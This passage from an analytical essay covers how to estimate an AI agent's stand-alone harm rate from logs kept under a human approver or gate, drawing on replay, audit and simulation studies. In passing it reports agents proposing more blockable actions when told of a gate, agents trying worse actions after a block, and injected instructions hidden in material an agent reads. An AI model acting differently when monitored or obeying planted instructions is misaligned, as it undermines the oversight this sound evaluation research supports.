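A worst-case range that is four percentage points wide for actions is 46 points wide for tasks. A company that accepts harm in at most 5% of actions might not accept harm in up to 64% of tasks.

Independence is a strong assumption. The 100 harmful approved actions could all belong to five badly misunderstood tasks or to 100 different ones, so the same 1% of actions could spoil either 1% or 20% of tasks. Sinha and colleagues use a version of this formula as an illustration and state that it also assumes the agent never corrects itself. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as tasks got longer.

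The company can avoid the formula by looking at what happened first in each task. Until the approver first intervenes, the agent acts as it would have alone, unless knowing about the approver changes its behavior. Everything after that point may depend on the intervention. The expected counts for a log with the rates in the running example are as follows.

| What happened first | Tasks out of 500 | Would the agent alone have caused harm? |
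|---|---|---|
| Neither harm nor an intervention | 181 | No |
| An approved action caused harm | 64 | Yes |
| The approver intervened | 255 | Unknown |

The agent alone would have spoiled between 64 and 319 of the 500 tasks, or 13% to 64%. The lower limit is below the formula's 18% because in another 27 tasks the harm came after an intervention, and the agent might not have caused it if the approver had not intervened. These illustrative counts assume that errors are independent, but a company with a real log could count its tasks directly, and the range would be valid however the errors clustered.

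### Tasks that nobody interrupted

Judging the agent only by the tasks it finished without intervention understates how often its tasks would contain a harmful action. In the running example, the chance that the approver passes 20 actions in a row is 0.9604²⁰, or about 45%, so 223 tasks finish without intervention. About 42 of them, or 19%, contain a harmful action. If the agent acted alone, the rate would be 56%.

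Even in this example, where every task is equally hard, the untouched tasks look too good because the approver's interventions have taken many of the tasks with harmful proposals out of that group. Real tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose the approver intervenes in 1% of actions on easy tasks and 7% on hard ones, and half the tasks are of each kind. About 82% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones would finish untouched, so easy tasks would make up 78% of the untouched group. Short tasks are overrepresented too. At the running example's intervention rate, a five-action task has an 82% chance of finishing untouched, while a 100-action task has less than a 2% chance.

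Long tasks without interventions also seem scarce. According to an OpenAI report that *Atria Dawn* cites, people intervened at least once in more than half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The analyst could try to correct for this by giving extra weight to untouched tasks that resemble the interrupted ones. But a task is untouched only if the approver approves every action in it, so its weight is the product of the weights of all its actions. If an untouched task contains three large refunds, each with a 2% chance of approval and therefore a weight of 50, it counts as 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 tasks. Most logs would contain no such task, and in a log that did, it would outweigh everything else.

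*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon", because the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 500 patients to evaluate AI systems that chose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. After the weights were multiplied, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients that would be as informative) was 1.9 for the main system. It was only 2.46 even for a model trained to imitate the doctors' decisions, because small differences at each step had multiplied.

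Pei and colleagues combined the weights with a model of patients' outcomes, so their estimates did not depend on only two patients. But the less the weights contribute, the more the estimates depend on that model. They estimated the value of one comparison system at 1.136, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

Some methods avoid multiplying weights by comparing how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the old and new decision rules. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that these methods still need overlap. Here, the overlap must cover situations as well as actions. If an approver blocks every deletion of a customer database, the log contains no situations in which the database is gone. Reweighting the log therefore can't show whether the agent would restore a backup or carry on with the task after a deletion.

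### Errors the agent might have repaired

The unobserved consequences discussed so far mostly make the agent look better than it is, but they can also make it look worse, because an agent may notice a mistake and fix it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop software and identified 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 725 of these (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The share was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. In one case, an agent booking a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem and returned to the airline's site.

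An approver who had blocked that typing would have correctly identified an error, but would have been wrong to infer that the task would fail. In the running example, 56% of 20-action tasks are spoiled. If the agent repairs 52% of its errors, each independently of the others, and a task counts as spoiled only when an error is still there at the end, that share falls to about 32%.

That adjustment is probably too generous for actions an approver would stop. The errors Duan and colleagues counted include typing in the wrong box, which is visible at once and easy to undo, and unproductive loops. Dokme and colleagues took 129 uncorrected mistakes that had changed stored data, restored the situation just after each one, and had 12 models continue from there. The best model recovered completely from only 16% of the mistakes without help, and from 27% with instructions for the repair. At a repair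 rate of 16%, the agent in the running example would still spoil about half its tasks.

The two studies also set different standards. Duan and colleagues required only that the agent resolve the local error, while Dokme and colleagues counted a recovery as complete only if the agent also finished the task and told the user, if there was one, about the mistake. The models in the latter study were usually continuing from another model's mistake. For 15 of the 129 mistakes, Dokme and colleagues proved that no available action could reverse the damage, and for another 57 they could not establish whether a repair existed. Where they could pinpoint when a repair became impossible, it was at the mistaken action itself. An agent's ability to correct itself therefore offers little protection when it is about to do something irreversible.

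An agent can complete a task successfully without repairing its mistake. In 40 of 84 successful runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, the original error remained, in some cases as a duplicate payment. A company that recorded only whether each task succeeded would miss these errors even with no approver involved.

### Identical logs from different agents

An agent may also respond to a block by trying something worse. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that records made without a gate cannot always show how well a gate would work, because they don't contain the agent's responses to being blocked.

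The proof uses two systems, A and B, that each propose two actions. In both, the first action is harmful with some probability, say 10%. If the first action runs, the second is always harmless, so the two systems produce identical records when the gate blocks nothing. If the gate blocks the first action, A's second action is still harmless, but B proposes a new harmful action with some probability, say 50%. The gate's judge gives every action the same score, so its scores don't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

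To guarantee that no harm occurs, the gate must block every first action, which blocks 0.9 harmless actions per task on average. It can then let the second action through in system A, but in system B it must block that action too, which raises the average to 1.4. Any method that uses only the ungated records and the judge's scores has the same information about both systems, so it gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one.

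Ray also ran an agent on simulated tasks in which attackers had hidden instructions in the material it read. In 389 pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With a gate based on a different model, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what agents do. Ordinary variation between runs might explain some of them, and a second set of ungated runs could check this.

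A company with an approval log has the reverse problem, because it has seen how the agent behaves with an approver and wants to know what the agent would do without one. Ray's result does not cover this case, but a similar example does. Suppose two agents each carry out 1,000 tasks of two actions. In 100 of each agent's tasks, the approver blocks a harmful first proposal, and the second proposal is harmless. All other proposals are harmless and approved, so the two logs are identical.

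Without the approver, agent A does nothing else wrong after its harmful first action, while agent B builds on the mistake and causes harm again. Agent A's stand-alone error rate is 5% and agent B's is 10%, but no calculation from the log could distinguish the two agents.

The worst-case range for single actions fails here as well. The approver stopped 100 of 2,000 proposals and no approved action caused harm, so the range is 0% to 5%, which excludes agent B's harm rate. The range allows for any outcome of the stopped actions, but it assumes that later proposals would have been the same if those actions had run. The task-based range does not need this assumption. It runs from 0% to 10% of tasks and includes both agents' rates, since each would cause harm in 10% of tasks.

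The reverse argument is weaker when the approver sometimes makes mistakes. In the running example, the approver passed 100 harmful actions, so the log contains some evidence of what the agent does after causing harm. But the approver failed to recognise these actions as harmful, and the agent may respond differently to more obvious ones. The approver may also have intervened again soon after. If the approver catches 75% of harmful actions and misses are independent, three harmful actions in a row would all run only about once in 64 times.

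## Can blocked actions be judged, replayed or simulated afterwards?

Releasing a random share of blocked actions shows what they do, but some of them do harm. A company can try to fill in the missing outcomes without releasing any actions by asking someone to judge them, running them in a copy of the system, or simulating what would have followed.

### A second opinion

In the running example, the company could give a second reviewer the 396 stopped actions and ask which would have caused harm. If the reviewer picked out 300, the company would put the stand-alone error rate at 4%. But that figure would depend on the reviewer's opinion of those 300 actions, because they were stopped before anyone could observe whether they caused harm.

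Some of those opinions would be very reliable. For example, a reviewer can tell that a 900-dollar refund was a mistake if the order record shows a price of 90 dollars. The reviewer also has more time than the approver had and can use later facts, such as whether anyone needed the backup that the agent tried to delete. Judging whether a blocked email would have lost a customer is much harder.

A reviewer who knows that a colleague blocked an action may also defer to that decision. The company can reduce this problem by mixing in approved actions and hiding which ones were blocked.

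A model judge's consistency is weak evidence that its verdicts are right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service episodes in a simulated airline and shop. A model read each transcript and judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly. When it judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts agreed with a comparison of the final database and the correct one only 56.2% of the time.

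Two people also labelled 120 of the episodes and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a database change that the policy forbade. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when given the policy document. A stronger model passed six without the document. With it, the model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

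A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. The rule needed an answer key, which a company doesn't have for its own customers' requests.

Im also tested automatic gates that checked the evidence before each database change. In the cases Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because their summary of the evidence left out the order's status and the customer's authentication. Similarly, a second reviewer who reads only what the approver saw can repeat the approver's mistake.

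### Correcting a cheap judge

Careful review of every stopped action is expensive, so a company may prefer to have a model judge them all and then correct the total for the model's measured error rates. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, and it works only if the model is as accurate on the stopped actions as on the cases used to measure those rates.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error when this is not so. Let q be the share of stopped actions that would cause harm, s the judge's chance of recognising a harmful action and t its chance of recognising a harmless one. With subscript 0 for the test cases and 1 for the stopped actions, the corrected estimate of q is wrong by

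[q(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − q)(t₀ − t₁)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

Suppose the company tests its judge on approved actions, where outcomes are known, and finds that it recognises 90% of harmful actions and 95% of harmless ones. On the stopped actions, which are less familiar, it recognises only 60% of harmful ones. The corrected estimate of q is then 49% instead of 76%, and the stand-alone error rate is 2.9% instead of 4%.

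Differences of this size do occur. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three model judges that graded agents that use websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of trajectories, but 18% to 48% on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long tasks differ in other ways.

They propose having people label a random sample of the cases being judged, where each case has a known chance of selection. The estimate is the judge's total plus the errors found in the sample, scaled up to all the cases. This is the doubly robust estimator from the discussion of reweighting, except that the evaluator sets the selection probabilities instead of having to guess them.

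In the running example, suppose the judge calls 320 of the 396 stopped actions harmful. Investigators examine a random 99 of the 396, a quarter, and find ten false alarms and five misses. The judge therefore overcounts by five in the sample and by about 20 overall, which gives an estimate of 300 harmful actions. The 95% interval is roughly 274 to 326, so the stand-alone error rate for this log is between about 3.7% and 4.3%. Most of the precision comes from the investigators' 99 labels, which would give an interval of 271 to 329 without the judge.

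Ameur and colleagues compared the fixed correction with a random audit on a partly synthetic test with four agents. The fixed correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time. With the random audit, the average error was below 0.3 percentage points for every agent, and the intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

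Adding more model judges was less dependable than adding a human audit. Three judges with independent errors can in principle replace human labels, but the method's typical error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' errors became more alike. With a 10% human audit, the typical error stayed below one point.

The results come mostly from simulations, and the method treats the human labels as correct. For stopped actions, the audit shows what careful investigators would conclude if they reviewed every case. If they consistently overestimate the danger of unfamiliar commands, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't remove that bias.

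### Choosing which verdicts to check

Much of the work in a random audit goes to easy cases. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines random auditing with the judge's confidence. A person checks every verdict whose confidence falls below a threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest. At a 5% spot-check rate, each error found in a spot check counts as 20 errors. Errors found in spot checks raise the threshold, so the person checks more verdicts, while errors found below the threshold lower it.

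The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape checking at a chosen level. The method misses this target, in expectation, by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors

where γ is the spot-check rate and η controls how fast the threshold moves. With both at 5%, the numerator is 40. If the judge makes 4,000 errors, the result is within one percentage point of the target. If it makes 60, which is plausible for 396 stopped actions, the limit is 67 points and the guarantee is worthless. The method therefore suits a large company with a steady stream of blocks better than a one-off review.

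Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on 7,040 responses to unsafe requests. People had judged about 30% of these responses unsafe. GPT-5.4 voted eight times on each response, and the share of safe votes served as the confidence score. The share of unsafe responses that escaped review stayed close to the target. On a second set of 1,361 responses, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, two of the three versions of the method slightly exceeded the target.

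These tests assume that the person checking is always right. That is a reasonable approximation when the person can read the unsafe text, but someone checking a blocked action has to predict what it would have done.

### Running the blocked action in a copy

The company doesn't need to predict an action's effects if it can run the action somewhere safe. In an example from *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that use tools, a model might call a function to filter out job candidates using a field that no candidate record contains. A judge could reasonably label the call harmful because of its evident intent, but the call would change nothing. To check such labels, the researchers ran stored tool calls in a sandbox and compared the data before and after.

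*StateMirror* (2026) describes a checker that looks for calls based on things that don't exist, such as a missing file. In one test, the checker only reported problems and let the coding agent continue, so its warnings could be compared with what happened next. It flagged 50 of 3,829 actions, and 46 of those 50 failed as soon as they ran. This is a good result, but a call to a missing file fails at once, while many of the actions that worry an approver would succeed and do damage later.

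Zhao and colleagues developed AGENT-RISK to follow those consequences by combining log replay with running the agent again from saved states. It compares the rule that produced the log with a proposed new rule, and steps through each recorded task until the two rules first make different decisions. Suppose a monitor gave an agent's four tool calls risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The old rule ran every call and the new one acts on scores above 0.94, so the rules agree on the first two calls and differ on the third.

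| Case | What the new rule does | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Makes the same decisions throughout | The log |
| Stop | Ends the task at the first difference | Harm logged before that point, plus a value the operator sets for the unfinished task |
| Continue | Lets the task go on differently | Similar logged cases, a rerun or bounds |

If the new gate ends the task at the third call, it prevents any harm from the last two calls but not from the first two. The log holds everything needed to judge that result except how bad it is to leave the task unfinished, which the operator has to decide. If the gate refuses the call and lets the agent try something else, the log is not enough, because the agent never faced a refusal and the log can't show what it would have done next.

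A log collected under a permissive rule is therefore enough to evaluate a stricter rule that stops tasks. In one test, replaying 1,000 logged episodes predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes under a gate that stops tasks, and harm occurred in 3.0% of 1,000 live episodes with the gate. The difference is within sampling error.

Removing an approver loosens the rule instead, so a task moves into the "continue" case at the first blocked action. In the earlier example of 500 tasks, the approver intervened in 255 before any harm occurred, and the log doesn't show how those would have ended without the approver. Evaluators need to rerun those tasks or put bounds on their outcomes.

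### The 7,200-episode test

Zhao and colleagues tested the "continue" case with an agent that carried out computer tasks in a sandbox. They defined harm as breaking one of four rules, such as using the network or altering files outside the work area. They recorded 7,200 episodes in which every call ran, and saved the state of the sandbox before each call that a monitor scored as fairly risky. They considered two gates that would refuse risky calls and allow up to two retries.

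For each episode in which a gate would have refused a call, the researchers restored the state just before the first such call, refused it and let the agent continue. They finalized their predictions before looking at the results of live runs with the gates in place.

| Share of episodes with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
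| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The rule for approving a gate, also set in advance, required harm of at most 25% and task success of at least 37%, with allowance for sampling error. The log alone was not enough to decide whether either gate met the rule. With the reruns, gate 2 passed and gate 1 failed, and the live runs led to the same decisions.

Easier ways of analysing the log gave less accurate estimates. Treating each refusal as the end of the task gave 24.5% for gate 1, which was below the limit, so a company that relied on this figure would have approved the wrong gate. Deleting the refused calls and keeping the rest of each episode gave 31.1% and 19.0%, both too high.

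The reruns needed 3,961 continuations and used 15% as many agent calls as the live tests, excluding the calls used to make the original log. Including those calls raises the figure to 66%, although a company with an existing log has already made them.

The study by Zhao and colleagues is the best evidence so far that reruns can stand in for outcomes missing from an agent's log, but it has limits. In all four comparisons, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the reruns predicted. The agents were open models of moderate size from one family, working in a sandbox and a simulated airline. All the logs came from a rule that let every action run, so the study did not test what happens when an approver is removed.

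The same procedure could still work in that direction. The company would restore each task to its state before the first intervention, run the agent's original proposal and let the agent finish alone. If the stand-alone rate is 56%, as in the earlier example, rerunning a random 100 of the 255 unsettled tasks would be enough to narrow the range from 13–64% to about 53–59%.

### What the log must hold

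Replay depends on the log recording when harm occurred. Zhao and colleagues used 300 episodes to certify that harm under a stopping gate was at most 6.4% when the log gave the time of each harmful step. When the log recorded only whether each episode contained harm, the same episodes gave an upper bound of 15.9%, because nobody could tell which harms came before the stop.

The log has to include a human approver's decisions, but it can leave out those of an automatic gate, which anyone with the scores can recompute.

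Reruns require much more. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six things a record must hold before anyone can rerun a decision under different conditions:

- the exact version of the model
- everything the model had in front of it, including its tools and memory
- the random seed and sampling settings, or known limits on how much the output varies
- what the monitor could see
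- the permissions and policies in force
- enough about the surrounding systems to recreate the effects of each tool

An ordinary approval log lacks most of these. Nobody can add them a year later if the customer's account has since changed.

Saving states takes planning too, but the storage and time required look manageable. Zhao and colleagues saved 16,456 states in 441 gigabytes, taking about three seconds for each. In the running example, a company interested only in its approver's interventions would need to save at most 396 states.

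A saved state is useful only if an agent restarted from it behaves as it would have live. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this against a standard set in advance rather than assume it. In an early attempt by Zhao and colleagues, restored states from later in a task failed all ten checks. Their later checks passed but compared only the files.

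*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding which step caused an agent to fail, repeats every earlier action and confirms that each response matches the original exactly. It then reruns the task five times with a corrected action and, as a control, five times with the agent's original action. If the original action now often succeeds, the correction deserves less credit. A company that reruns blocked actions in a copy of its systems could add a similar control by rerunning approved actions that are known to have caused harm. If those actions cause no harm in the copy, it is missing something that the real systems had.

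Small errors in restoration have a limited effect on the estimate. If reruns and live operation give different results in at most 5% of cases, and 255 of 500 tasks (51%) need reruns, the estimate can be wrong by at most 5% × 51%, or about 2.6 percentage points.

Starting from a clean copy is a more serious mistake. Zhao and colleagues had one agent begin a task and a second agent finish it. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of these relays, but in 17.8% of runs when it started the same tasks from scratch. When it started from the saved handoff, it broke them in almost 12% of runs.

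### New models and agents that know about the gate

Old logs are much less useful when the model changes. Zhao and colleagues gave a newer, larger model the recorded inputs from 99 episodes, and it reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all 99, but only two when the researchers changed the low-level software that ran it. A company that upgrades its agent therefore can't reuse the old agent's replay and has to run the new agent from the beginning of each task.

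The agent may also know that someone is checking it. In 400 matched sets of runs, a stopping gate ended 153 episodes when the prompt didn't mention it and 181 when it did, so the agent proposed actions the gate would block more often when told about the gate. Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 episodes either way. The extra text, more than its meaning, could have caused the change in proposals. But if an agent's instructions say that a person approves every action, a rerun should use the instructions that the unsupervised agent would have.

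### Crashes that safety drivers prevented

Rerunning a blocked action on a copy of a company's computers doesn't show how customers would have reacted. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because they can't restore a street to the moment before a safety driver took over. They have therefore simulated what other people would have done if the driver hadn't intervened.

In 2015, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, told California regulators that its test drivers had taken control of the cars 69 times for safety reasons. According to its simulations, 13 of those cases would otherwise have ended in contact with another object.

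*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) gives a fuller account, covering 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona. Almost all of the driving was in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel. It lists 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were real collisions that, according to the simulation, would have been worse if the operator had not taken over.

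| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

If the simulations are right, the actual collisions misrepresent the kind of danger as well as the amount. In every actual rear-end collision, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Collisions with crossing and turning traffic are almost absent from the record because operators prevented them. Five of the eight collisions serious enough to set off an airbag were simulated, including the worst one.

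The simulation began at the moment of takeover and ran for a few seconds. Waymo fed the recorded position, speed and sensor data into the car's software from that date and computed where the car would have gone. If its path never overlapped with anyone else's recorded path, Waymo counted no contact. If the paths did overlap, Waymo replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve, since a driver behind the car, for example, would probably have slowed down if the car had slowed for a pedestrian. The simulations produced no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers.

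This second step is sensible, but it applies only to apparent collisions. If the first step showed no contact, that result stood, even though the other driver might have reacted badly to what the car would have done. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some cases without simulated contact might have ended in a collision if, say, the other driver had been distracted. They also gave each person a single predicted reaction instead of a range. For a car driving towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road, they assumed that its driver was impaired and would not have swerved.

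Real driverless driving is an imperfect check on the simulations. The 2020 data include only 65,000 driverless miles, with one collision. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes Waymo's first million miles without anyone behind the wheel, which included 20 contacts, 18 of them minor. That is a higher rate than 47 in 6.1 million miles, but the later driving used newer software and covered a larger area, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simulations were accurate.

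The same review cites an analysis that found 68% of takeovers occurred in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. Waymo's figure is below 0.1%, but it includes takeovers for any reason, which is much broader than the definition in some of California's reporting rules. An estimate of how many interventions were necessary depends heavily on which interventions the analyst counts.

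According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo later reviewed simulated collisions after takeovers to confirm that its test scenarios covered the problems seen on the road. This use requires less accuracy, because a simulated collision can reveal a missing test even if it would not have happened exactly that way. An agent's blocked actions could similarly supply test cases for the next version.

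### Simulators that learned from safe endings

Waymo's models of human reactions drew on data from real collisions and near-collisions. But a simulator trained only on ordinary records can have the same gap it is supposed to fill. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) studied models that generate video of what will happen next on a road. Most of their training footage came from drives that ended safely, partly because the drivers and safety operators who recorded it had avoided crashes.

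The researchers gave two such models footage and vehicle movements from the last two seconds before real accidents. Every clip ended in a collision, but the models often produced a future without one. A new model trained on roughly equal amounts of accident and routine footage predicted collisions more faithfully, and still seldom predicted one in ordinary driving. A simulator trained on an approval log would have the same gap, because the log contains no outcomes for blocked actions.

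Simulated customers also behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably than people did. A simulation of a blocked email could therefore miss the complaint that would have made the email harmful.

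*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

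Checking a simulator for realism may not reveal such problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made simulated users give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three existing sets of simulator tests detected the bias.

### Matching the method to the action

Reruns are the best choice for actions, such as edits to files and records, whose effects stay inside systems the company can copy. This includes many irreversible actions, such as deleting the only customer database, because running the deletion on a copy does no harm and shows exactly what would have been lost.

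When the harm depends on how people react, running the action in a copy of the system shows only the first step, such as the email leaving or the money moving. Careful review of a random sample is then the better main source of evidence, and simulation can suggest reactions the reviewers had not considered. Simulation deserves more weight when people react within seconds and there are real records of similar cases that went badly, as with braking drivers. It is much harder to simulate whether a customer will leave months later.

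Some actions, such as publishing confidential data, are irreversible and have effects outside the company. If reviewers have no sound basis for judging one of these, the company should leave its outcome missing and accept a wider range of estimates.

The 396 stopped actions in the running example might divide as follows.

| Stopped actions | Number | Method | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to files and records | 240 | Rerun in a copy | 190 |
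| Emails and refunds | 120 | Careful review | 60 to 100 |
| Disclosures that nobody can judge | 36 | None | 0 to 36 |

Adding the 100 harmful approved actions gives between 350 and 426 harms in 10,000 proposals, or 3.5% to 4.3%, compared with the worst-case range of 1.00% to 4.96%. The new range is valid only if the copy is faithful and the reviewers' limits of 60 and 100 are wide enough, and it still treats each proposal separately. More reruns would hardly narrow the range, because all its remaining width comes from the 156 actions the company could not run in a copy.
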